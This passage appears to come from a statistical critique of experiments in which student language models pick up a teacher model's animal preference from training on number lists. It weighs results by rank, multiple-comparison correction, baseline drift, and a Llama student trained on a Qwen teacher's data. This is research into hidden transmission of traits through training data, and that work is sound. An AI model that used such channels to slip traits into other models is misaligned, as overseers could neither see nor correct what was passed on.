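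It is reasonably clear that something transfers at some ranks for the eagle, owl and wolf. The owl stayed above 10% at all five tested ranks from 8 to 128, while students that answered under a different prompt from the one they trained with never exceeded 4%. If every rank used the same six sets of lists, though, those five results are not independent. The size of the preference is much less certain. The eagle's 71.9% is the highest result from ten ranks, and the ranks on either side of it gave 35.3% and 29.3%.

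Correction for many comparisons only guards against false positives. It could not have helped Nief and colleagues detect the dolphin preference, which they missed at every rank. Feng and colleagues transferred that preference after tuning the learning rate.

Baseline drift could explain even some results that look decisive when answers are the unit of analysis. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a Qwen teacher's lists, and the student then named the cat in a few percent of its answers. The model had not named the cat in any of 1,000 answers before training, which would have been unlikely at a true rate above 0.3%, so the change is real. But the comparison is between one student and an untrained model, so even a tiny p-value would not rule out drift.
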